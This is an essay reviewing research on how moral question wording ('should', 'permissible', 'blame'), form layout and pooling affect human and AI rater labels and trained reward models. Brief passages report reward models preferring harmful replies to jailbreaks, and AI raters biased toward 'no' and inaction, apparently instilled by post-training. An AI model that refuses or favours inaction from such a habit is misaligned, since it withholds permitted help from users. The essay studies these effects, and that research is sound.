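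In medical cases, too, the standard people apply can depend on both the agent and the act. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but not the same decision by a machine. They allow either to disobey an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. A developer can't correct for differences like these by adding a fixed amount to every judgement of an AI, so raters would have to judge the AI itself in the kind of case it will face.

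Shank and DeSanti provide the closest evidence to everyday software. They asked people about seven real incidents, including one in which a passport-photo system registered Asian applicants as having their eyes closed. Stuart and Kneer report that people readily called the AI's behaviour wrong, but that fewer than half said a moral violation had occurred. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* instead summarises the same research as showing that people do consider such incidents moral violations. If Stuart and Kneer's account is right, asking whether an AI's behaviour was "wrong" and asking whether it was a "moral violation" can produce opposite majorities. Some participants may have used "wrong" to mean only that the software had malfunctioned, and raters could naturally read "Is this reply wrong?" the same way.

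Chen and Xie acknowledge a further limit, that their story didn't specify whether the engineers who programmed the robot wrote explicit rules or trained it on data. People may judge a written rule more strictly than behaviour that emerged from training, because the rule looks more deliberate and no designer fully controlled the trained behaviour. Chat assistants learn much of their behaviour from data, including the raters' own labels, so a rater who understood this might reasonably feel partly responsible for the reply.

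## What different wordings do to a reward model

A difference between wordings affects the finished assistant only if it persists through training. If moral words differ only in how strict they are, the difference should disappear when raters compare two replies, because the stricter standard applies to both. If raters make a separate judgement for each word, reward models trained on different words should rank some replies in opposite orders. If raters form their answers on the spot, random inconsistency should shrink the gaps between scores, but the effects of anything the wording reliably brings to mind should remain. The role view doesn't imply a particular result, but a developer who accepts it needs a reward model that can keep answers to different questions separate.

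### One pair of replies and three questions

Suppose a developer asks 100 raters whether the assistant should offer the accurate job reference (B) or refuse (C), and 80 choose (B). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these labels scores (B) higher by ln(80/20), or 1.39 points. The developer then asks another 100 raters which reply would make the assistant less blameworthy, and 40 choose (B). A reward model that fits these labels scores (C) higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41 points.

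If the developer pools the two sets without recording which question each label came from, (B) wins 120 of 200 comparisons and leads by 0.41. That lead implies that 60% of raters prefer (B), which is 20 points too low for "should" and 20 points too high for "less blameworthy". The result also depends on the mix of questions, since (B) leads only if more than a quarter of the labels come from the "should" question. A developer could set that proportion by accident, for instance by collecting more labels for whichever question is cheaper to ask.

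"Is it permissible?" creates a different problem. Suppose 85 of 100 raters permit both replies, ten permit only (B) and five permit only (C). To train on comparisons, the developer must decide how to handle the 85 ties. Counting each as half a win for both replies gives (B) 52.5% of the comparisons and a lead of just 0.10. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) dropped ties when training a reward model on comparisons. Doing that here gives (B) ten wins out of 15 and a lead of 0.69, but that lead reflects the opinions of only 15 people. A model that predicts the yes/no answers directly would not need a rule for ties. It would estimate that 95% of raters permit (B) and 90% permit (C), which is useful for setting limits but gives little reason to prefer either reply.

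The 40% figure for blame assumes that blame labels would favour refusal, which nobody has tested. Blame depends partly on what an agent causes. If the user deletes the sentence about the theft from the accurate letter, the assistant has helped to produce a deception, whereas a refusal leaves the user with nothing to edit. But people in the mine-train studies blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act, and a rater may also blame an assistant for being useless. Training on blame would make the assistant refuse more often if the prediction is right, but could make it refuse less often if the prediction is wrong.

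### Why pooled labels follow a Borda count

Pooling can have stranger effects when there are more than two replies. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analysed the effects of hidden context, which is anything that influences raters' answers but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity and the criterion the rater applied. The question put to raters also fits the definition if the developer didn't record it.

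They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Here, it amounts to a reply's average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = average over all replies b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally common, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score. At the best fit, the scores satisfy this condition for every reply a:

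Σ_b [σ(r_a − r_b) − P(a preferred to b)] = 0

In words, the wins that the model predicts for a reply, added up over all its rivals, equal the wins that raters actually gave it. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the reply with more actual wins must have the higher score. (The proof also covers the common case in which the developer adds a small penalty for large scores.)

For the job reference, this means that the scores of (B) and (C) depend partly on how each does against the misleading letter (A). Suppose raters answer as follows, with equal numbers of labels for each question:

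| Comparison | "Should" | "Less blameworthy" | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B over A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| C over A | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The 50% would make sense if many raters blamed the assistant for disclosing the theft, which could cost the former employee a job. In the pooled data, (B) wins 65% of its comparisons on average and (C) wins 67.5%. The fitted model therefore scores (C) about 0.08 points above (B), although (B) wins 60% of the direct comparisons between them. The model would score (B) well above (C) if the developer collected only "should" labels, and would probably still score (B) higher if the developer pooled the labels but rarely showed raters (A).

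Pooling isn't always harmful. If a question makes raters harsher on every reply by the same amount, the change cancels out when replies are compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling preserves the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds independent random variation to each reply, drawn from the same (reasonably ordinary) distribution. On the single-judgement view, wording might satisfy one of these conditions. Blame is unlikely to satisfy either, because outcomes affect it and some replies have worse outcomes than others.

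Another of their results shows a limit on what any method can recover from comparisons alone. Suppose half of the labels come from each question. In one case, (B) is better than (C) by three points on "should" and worse by one point on blame, so it is better on average. In another, (B) is better by one point on "should" and worse by three on blame, so it is worse on average. Without random error, raters would split 50–50 in both cases, so a developer who sees only their choices can't tell the cases apart.

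### Two criteria in one reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the pooling problem on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmful one. They trained reward models from Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and checked which reply each reward model scored higher in 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into harmful behaviour. Each pair contained a safe reply and a harmful one.

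| Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful reply to a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The choice of criterion affected what the trained models preferred. The pooled model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the model trained only on helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful reply about seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. But "helpful" and "harmful" differ in meaning much more than "should" and "permissible" do, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect of swapping one moral word for another.

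In the experiment's original data, most requests in the helpfulness set were innocent and most in the harmlessness set were provocations. A reward model trained on both sets could use the request to identify which criterion had applied, and it used the right one. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63% of the time. Pooling is riskiest when raters are asked different questions about similar cases. A developer who asks about blame only after accidents and about "should" only for new requests may avoid the worst effects, because the type of case shows which question was asked.

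### Changing the layout of the form

Less obvious changes to a rating form can also affect a trained model. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the form:

- Version A showed both categories and "neither" on one screen.
- Version B asked about hate speech on one screen and offensive language on the next.
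- Version C reversed that order.
- Version D had people label a whole batch of up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then go through the batch again for offensive language.
- Version E reversed the order of the two batches.

Everyone read the same definitions and examples, so the versions differed in layout and order, not in wording. Even so, the share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% in version A to 33.5% in version D. For offensive language, it ranged from 51.6% in version A to 59.0% in version E.

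Kern and colleagues then trained separate classifiers on each version's labels, using BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. They tested the classifiers on labels from all five versions and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on tweets with and without the label. Balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The classifiers didn't do better on labels from their own version of the form, which they should have done if each had learned a distinct standard.

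The models also agreed with each other more than the labels did. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority hate-speech labels from different versions and 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions. With three raters per tweet, many of the differences in the majority labels were probably due to chance, and training averaged some of them out. The remaining disagreement is hard to attribute to the form, because Kern and colleagues don't report how much two models trained on the same version agree. The study is good evidence that the form changes labels, but weaker evidence that this leads models to classify tweets by different standards.

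### Asking for facts or for a verdict

Changing what raters are asked to judge has a clearer effect. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared questions about facts with questions about whether something breaks a rule. They invented four rules, covering dress, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content. For each rule, two groups judged 2,000 pictures or comments, with 20 people from each group judging each item. One group said which features were present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if a person reported any of them. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

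The factual answers produced more violations, although the two methods should logically agree. The difference was less than eight percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals, and was 63% among meals whose features people disagreed about.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counted a violation if someone answered "yes" to even one feature, however carelessly. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they hadn't seen a rule. This comparison is imperfect too, because those who saw no violation may not have bothered to tick features. Telling the factual group what the judgements were for, such as whether clothes would suit an office, didn't remove the gap. In a smaller check, asking whether items complied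 with the rule rather than violated it made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

They then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts on new items. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was similar to that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. Testing against verdicts gave an advantage to the models trained on verdicts. That is reasonable if the developer wants to reproduce people's verdicts, but a developer who wanted to identify skirts and sugary meals would have reason to test against the factual labels.

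The result resembles a threshold shift, because the factual labels were usually harsher. A classifier that outputs "violation" or "no violation" has a cutoff, so harsher training labels lead to harsher predictions. A shift that affected all replies equally would cancel out in comparisons, so the study is more relevant to "permissible" labels that set limits than to "should" labels that rank replies. It also suggests that a safety filter trained on "Is this harmful?" may block more replies than people would prohibit if asked directly.

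### Ratings, comparisons and the choice of test

A developer can also change a label by asking for a score instead of a comparison. Bansal and colleagues collected both for the same replies and turned the scores into rankings. The two methods disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and 59.4% of 42,000 by GPT-3.5. Those figures include cases where one method produced a tie and the other a winner, so they don't mean most preferences reversed.

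*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) gives a better idea of how often preferences reverse, because its 33 annotators used both methods on the same items. They gave the same answer under both methods 60% of the time, favoured opposite replies about 12% of the time, and chose a tie under just one method the other 28% of the time. When two people used the same method, they agreed 54% to 59% of the time, so changing the method affected the answers about as much as changing the person. Without a test in which people repeated the same task, we can't tell how much of the difference between methods was ordinary inconsistency.

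Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each model picked the best of several replies from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and people judged the results. When people compared replies, the comparison-trained model's picks raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model's picks raised it by 5.3. When people scored replies, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. The reward models also used different training formulas, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison-trained model had a clear advantage only when people compared replies, which a developer who ran only that test would have missed.

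Developers usually check a reward model on labels set aside from its training data. If raters answered "How much blame does it deserve?" for every label, high accuracy on the set-aside labels would show only that the model predicts how much blame raters assign. It wouldn't show whether people think the assistant should behave as it did.

### What random errors can and can't imitate

Perhaps a reward model can tolerate a few labels that answer the wrong question, just as it tolerates careless raters. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured that tolerance by swapping the preferred and rejected replies in part of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and two billion parameters, and tested them on labels left intact. For the smaller model, accuracy changed as follows:

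| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster than accuracy did. It halved when Wu swapped 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair with 10% of the labels swapped. At 30% that description understates the drop, because the smaller model had lost roughly a quarter of its initial lead of about 17 points over chance.

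The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures diverge. If a share s of labels is swapped at random, a reply that originally won with probability p now wins with probability (1 − s)p + s(1 − p). When 80% of raters prefer (B), swapping 22% of the labels halves its reward lead over (C), but (B) stays ahead until half of the labels are swapped. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so it can stay high while the lead shrinks.

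A smaller lead can still matter. Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to choose among them, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the original labels. The gains shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption the choices were no better than random. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they chose from more replies, but that would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

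Changing the question differs from swapping labels at random because it can push all the affected labels the same way. For one pair of replies in the invented example, pooling equal numbers of "should" and "less blameworthy" labels has the same effect as swapping a third of the "should" labels. But training on the blame labels alone would put (C) ahead, which random errors below 50% could never do. It also matters which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. It reversed 23% when the swapped pairs had the largest gaps, and 20% when they were chosen at random. Wording probably has the most influence on close calls, so its effect could be worse than that of an equal amount of random error. However, Wu swapped every one of the closest pairs, and a new moral word would probably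 reverse fewer of them.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained reward models on matched "should", "permissible" and "blame" labels for the same replies. A related paper, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), tests existing reward models on moral cases by turning the ETHICS benchmark into pairs of better and worse answers. "Better" means the morally acceptable action in one part of the benchmark, the more reasonable excuse in another and the more pleasant situation in a third. A reward model could do well on one part and badly on another because its own raters had answered a different question. The study can't test that explanation because it doesn't control how the models were trained.

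Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest in method because they changed only the question and then trained on the answers, although their questions were about a delivery van rather than moral cases. They also found that when they trained people to follow the partial-return rule, the rewards an algorithm learned from those people's choices led to comparatively poor driving, so labels that better fit an algorithm's assumptions don't necessarily produce a better reward model.

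A direct test would randomly assign raters to the three questions, show every group the same pairs of replies, and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. Two groups would also need to answer the same question, to show how much reward models differ when only the raters change. If the "should" and "blame" models disagreed no more than the two models trained on the same question, wording would have had no detectable effect on training. The test would be hardest to design for "permissible". Raters can easily say which reply the assistant should give, but "Which reply is more permissible?" is an odd question, and asking about each reply separately would change the format as well as the word.

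### Keeping the question with the label

The easiest precaution is to store the question alongside each answer. Balagopalan and colleagues also ask developers to publish the wording and say what the data is suitable for. Kern and colleagues recommend using several versions of a form so that a model doesn't depend on the quirks of one. For moral questions, this works only if the developer records which version each rater saw. Otherwise, the differences in wording become another source of hidden context.

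Pooling more answers does not necessarily make annotators agree more. When Dsouza and Kovatchev combined scores and comparisons for the same items, overall agreement barely changed (from 0.44 to 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha). On items where annotators had largely agreed, agreement fell from 0.72 to 0.55.

Asking raters to check their recorded answers may not help much either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of AI replies and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and 91% of the time they didn't object. So raters may confirm a label without having a settled opinion. The page no longer showed the other reply, though, and a check that showed both might catch more errors.

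Once the developer has recorded the questions, it could train a separate reward model for each, but each model would learn from fewer labels. The developer could then reject any reply that fewer than, say, 80% of raters would permit, and choose the remaining reply with the highest "should" score. In the invented example, this removes the misleading letter (assuming most raters consider it impermissible) and selects the accurate one. Adding the models' scores together would be harder to justify, because a point on the "should" scale may not equal a point on the blame scale.

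Another option is to give a single reward model the question as part of its input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, studied this approach for contexts such as a user's purpose or the criterion for a good answer. They proved a limit on the model's error, which can be written for questions as follows:

|d_q − e_g| ≤ |d_q − e_q| + |e_q − e_g|

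Here, d is the true gap between two replies, e is the model's estimate, q is the question raters answered and g is the question the model assumes. The first term on the right is the error that remains when g is the correct question. The second is the extra error that a wrong assumption can cause. If the model estimates a gap of 1.39 for "should" and −0.41 for blame, confusing the two questions can add as much as 1.79 points of error. Recording the question reduces the second term to zero.

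The approach works only if the model uses the context it is given. Pitis and colleagues tested this with more than 20,000 synthetic examples in which changing the context reversed the preference. A reward model with seven billion parameters scored 51.0% without the context, which is about chance, and 86.7% with it. After training on such examples, it scored 98.5%. On another dataset, built from varied instructions to a chatbot, the corresponding scores were 51.6%, 67.9% and 78.7%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the synthetic examples to be clear, and a context such as "considers the economic impact" is much easier to apply than the difference between "should" and "permissible". No one has tested whether a reward model would learn that difference from its input.

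A developer who trains such a model still has to choose which question to base the reward on: what the assistant should do, what it may do, or what would earn it the least blame. The method makes that choice visible and easy to change, but gives no guidance on how to make it.

Older datasets often don't record the question raters were asked. For these, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters applied different criteria. In their experiment, the replies themselves explained 0.89 of the variation for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer could use a drop like this to detect mixed questions. The developer can also make the assistant cautious by judging each reply near the bottom of its range. One version of this method cut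 the preference for harmful replies to jailbreaks from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from the caution, since the same model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time when it judged replies by their average score.

That caution could favour refusal in the job reference case. In the invented figures, the accurate letter wins 85% of its comparisons when raters are asked what the assistant should do, but only 45% when they are asked about blame. The refusal wins 57.5% on "should" and 77.5% on blame. Because the accurate letter's win rate varies more between wordings and has the lower minimum, a cautious developer would choose the refusal, even though most raters said the assistant should write the letter.

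## Whether AI raters react to wording as people do

If wording affects people's labels because they are tired or unsure, replacing them with a language model might solve the problem. A model doesn't get bored, and a developer can give it the same question thousands of times. But language models learn from text that people wrote and, in post-training, from labels that people supplied, so they could copy people's reactions to wording. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they also react in some ways that people don't.

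### Saying "no" to opposite questions

Someone is in an important meeting while their roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" are opposite questions, so a consistent person should say yes to one and no to the other. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most language models leaned towards "no" on both. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old models, and compared them with several hundred people in each of three studies.

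In the study based on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings. The models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. Cheung and colleagues conclude that people lack this bias. That holds for the questions they used, but on other questions people's answers have sometimes differed by 20 points depending on whether the wording was "forbid" or "allow".

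The models also favoured inaction more than people did. In dilemmas about helping others, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required none. People chose it about half the time in both cases. An AI rater with this bias might prefer a refusal (C) to the accurate job reference (B) simply because refusing is closer to doing nothing, though the study didn't test such choices.

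Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version with no fine-tuning had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Post-training on people's preferences may therefore have produced a bias that people don't have, perhaps because raters reward cautious replies. This evidence comes from only one family of models.

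### Separating a moral view from a response habit

A model that answers "no" may be rejecting the action, favouring the word "no", or choosing the last option on the form. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral answers.

Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, separates the three explanations by reversing one feature of the question at a time. The July 2026 study uses 20 dilemmas, 19 of them copied from Cheung and colleagues, and has four main steps:

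1. Ask the model to rate an action and its opposite on numerical scales, using many versions of the question. The combined ratings give the model's stance, θ, from −1 (keep to the moral rule) to +1 (break the rule for a better outcome).
2. Ask "Do you APPROVE" the action and, separately, "Do you OPPOSE" it, with nothing else changed.
3. Offer the answers as "yes or no" and then as "no or yes".
4. Replace "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and then swap the labels.

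The second step gives a measure of the pull towards one answer:

pull = P(yes to "approve") + P(yes to "oppose") − 1

A model that approves of an action 70% of the time and opposes it 30% of the time has a pull of 0. A model that always says no has a pull of −1. The third step divides the pull into a part due to the order of the options and a part due to the answer words:

| Model | Pull when offered "yes or no" | Due to order | Due to the answer word |
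|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | −0.86 | −0.33 | −0.53 |
| Claude Haiku, extended reasoning | −0.39 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet, extended reasoning | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.5 and two Gemini 3 models | Under 0.04 in size | | |

On these figures, Haiku said yes 7% of the time when the form offered "yes or no" and 40% of the time when it offered "no or yes", averaged over "approve" and "oppose". The Claude models favoured the last option, whereas people filling in written surveys tend to favour the first, so the models' preference wasn't simply copied from people.

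Huang describes the answers with a formula close to the threshold model from the single-judgement view:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

P is the probability that the model endorses breaking the rule, m is how far the form of the question shifts the answer, and s is how gradually the answers change with the model's stance, θ. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. If the model leans neither way (θ = 0), P is 66% with one version of the question and 34% with the other. If it strongly favours breaking the rule (θ = 0.9), P is 98% and 91%. The form therefore matters most in borderline cases, which are also where developers most need good labels.

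A blind test on ten new dilemmas partly supported the formula. For Haiku, it predicted an average pull from the answer word of −0.44, and the observed average was −0.49. But it predicted the pull in individual dilemmas poorly (r = 0.20), so a developer couldn't use it to correct single labels.

### A pull towards agreeing

When the July study used arbitrary labels, all the leading models nearly stopped favouring a particular verdict. Huang concluded that the models weren't inclined to reject actions as such. A November revision, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, complicates that conclusion. It covers ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 settings, with 1.35 million answers collected between late June and August 2026.

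In the revision, some newer models did have a pull towards agreeing. With the labels "A" and "B" and no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna had a pull of +0.42, which means it gave the agreeing answer 71% of the time across the "approve" and "oppose" wordings. Claude Sonnet 5's pull was +0.26 to +0.32. People answering surveys also tend to agree, which researchers call acquiescence, so these models may have the same tendency after all. An ordinary yes/no test would not have shown it in Luna, whose pull on that test was only −0.08.

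The result also depended on how Huang worded the opposite question. Rewriting the whole question, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose", reduced Luna's pull to between +0.07 and +0.13, which could be due to chance. It strengthened the pull towards "no" in Haiku 4.5 (from −0.74 to −0.94) and slightly in Sonnet 4.5 (from −0.91 to −0.96). A single number for a model's bias is therefore of little use to a developer whose form uses different words.

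"Approve" and "oppose" may not be true opposites either. An indifferent rater can honestly say no to both, as indifferent people apparently do with "allow" and "forbid". Huang's best reply is that models chose a definite course 97.5% of the time when asked to describe in their own words what they would do. However, that test did not include Haiku, one of the models with the strongest bias towards "no".

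For an AI rater, these habits could reverse a label. A model that leans towards "no" might say no to both "Is this reply harmful?" and "Is this reply acceptable?" The first answer would mark the reply as safe and the second as unsafe. Reasoning often reduces these habits, but not reliably. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 almost stopped favouring the last option but still favoured the word "no". Under some settings, models could reason but didn't. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning on 99.1% of requests.

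### "Acceptable", "right" and "should"

In Huang's ratings, a model's stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, on a scale from −1 to +1, across versions of the rating question. The choice of moral word ("acceptable", "right" or "should") explained 44.6% of the variation due to the question's form, while the direction of the rating scale explained 19.9% and its length 2% to 3%. Changing the moral word alone therefore moved the stance by very roughly 0.07 to 0.14.

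Huang treats the three words as equivalent and counts these differences as incoherence. On the distinct-judgements view, some of the differences could be correct. If an action and its opposite are both acceptable, a model should rate them about equally on "acceptable" but may still rate one much higher on "should". Another 25.3% of the variation came from the combination of word and scale direction. Differences in meaning between the words can't explain that part, because "should" means the same thing whether the highest number stands for yes or no.

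Despite these shifts, the models usually ranked the dilemmas in much the same order whichever version of the question they were asked. A measure of this consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. In this respect the models resemble the people studied by O'Hara and colleagues, whose ratings also depended far more on the case than on the moral word. Neither study asked how much blame an agent deserved, so the similarity may not extend to that question, which is the one most likely to change a ranking.

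### Blame verdicts on Reddit posts

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested verdicts about fault. They took 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 on Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. The researchers then changed either the post or the form of the request and counted how often the verdict changed:

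| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated run) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits to the post | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remarks added | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Different point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
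| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |

The system prompt is the part of the input where developers normally put standing instructions. Moving the same instructions there changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though their placement was irrelevant to the judgments and the model had been the most consistent on repeated runs.

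The 24.3% for point of view is harder to interpret. When the researchers rewrote a post in the first person without the forum's jargon, they also changed its closing question to "Am I at fault?" They adapted the instructions to each format too. Some verdicts may therefore have changed because "at fault" is about responsibility, while "the asshole" is partly about character.

The largest effect also involves a change of task. When the models were given only the post, they tended to offer support and practical advice. The share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. A person asked to advise a friend would probably also assign less blame than one asked to act as a judge. On the role view, a developer should expect this difference and decide which role it wants the model to take.

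Classification errors inflate the 55% too. Another model sorted the free-form replies into the five verdicts, and two people who did the same for 100 replies agreed only 66.1% of the time, though they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator. Huang's two AI judges agreed on 99.3% of free-text replies, but they only had to identify which of two actions a model had chosen. Removing the answer options may therefore work better for "What should the assistant do?" than for questions about blame.

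van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the request mattered more than any change to the post. Their samples don't quite support that comparison. They tested the request on equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, whereas in the full set 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample thus had an unusually large share of fragile cases. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in these tests.

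### The same tweets on twelve forms

The study that most directly compares AI raters with people didn't change the wording. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven GPT, Llama and Mistral models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4, label tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' earlier experiment on the layout of rating forms.

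The researchers kept the definitions and instructions the same but used 12 task designs. The models labelled the two categories together (in either order) or separately, saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and either stated their confidence or didn't. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design. Median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs. The models labelled between 14.5% and 53.0% of the same tweets as hate speech, depending on the model and design.

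The same change to a form sometimes moved models' and people's labels in opposite directions. Labelling both categories together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised it for the models by 2.7 points. Among designs without confidence scores, the spread between designs was 1.4 times as large for models as for people on offensive language, and 1.9 times as large on hate speech. These ratios are approximate because the two sets of designs weren't identical. Models also differed from one another, with batching raising hate-speech labels in three and lowering them in four. A developer who tests a form on people, or on one model, therefore can't safely assume that a different AI rater will react the same way.

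The consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for people are also less useful for AI raters. Repeating an item can expose a careless human rater, but an AI rater may give the same answer each time the item is repeated and a different one when the layout changes. In Huang's data, 40% of repeated rating questions got the same answer every time.

Asking the model how sure it is offers limited help. Reiter and colleagues say that confidence scores don't solve the problem, although in their results the scores predicted agreement with another design fairly well, with an average error of 5 to 6 points. The scores were much worse at predicting agreement with a human rater, with an average error of 16 to 22 points. Asking for them also changed the labels.

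### What the word "morally" does inside a model

Researchers can also look for the effect of a word in a model's internal workings. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied 14 openly available Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in November 2026. They wrote pairs of phrases, one better and one worse, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs involved morality, and others prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people checked the categories, leaving 227 pairs. The models completed each phrase with a verdict, both with and without "morally" before it.

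The researchers studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. In each model, the ten heads they had identified as moral accounted for about the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in the other pairs about conduct (a ratio of 1.00 with "morally" and 0.90 without it). The models apparently use much the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut.

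Liga and colleagues also examined "features", recurring patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers often try to label by topic. Many features that seemed to detect moral content mostly detected the word "morally". The models did represent the standard at stake separately, since they could name it 81% to 92% of the time. But removing that information weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

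A model can use the same components for differently worded questions and still answer them differently, because other parts of the model may supply different information. Shared components therefore don't establish the single-judgement view. The experiment also varied "morally", not "should", "permissible" or "blame". The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and completed raw text instead of answering a rating request. Repeating the experiment with "permissible" and "blameworthy" would show whether "blameworthy" makes a model draw more on what the agent knew.

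### When an AI rater should change its answer

An AI rater can fail by not reacting when a change of wording should matter. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small edits that greatly changed the meaning of 30 moral scenarios. In one scenario, someone closes a lift door before an elderly neighbour can get in. People rated this −2.36, where negative ratings mean immoral, but +1.22 when the neighbour was replaced with an elderly mosquito. GPT-4o-mini rated both versions as immoral, at −3.47 and −3.28.

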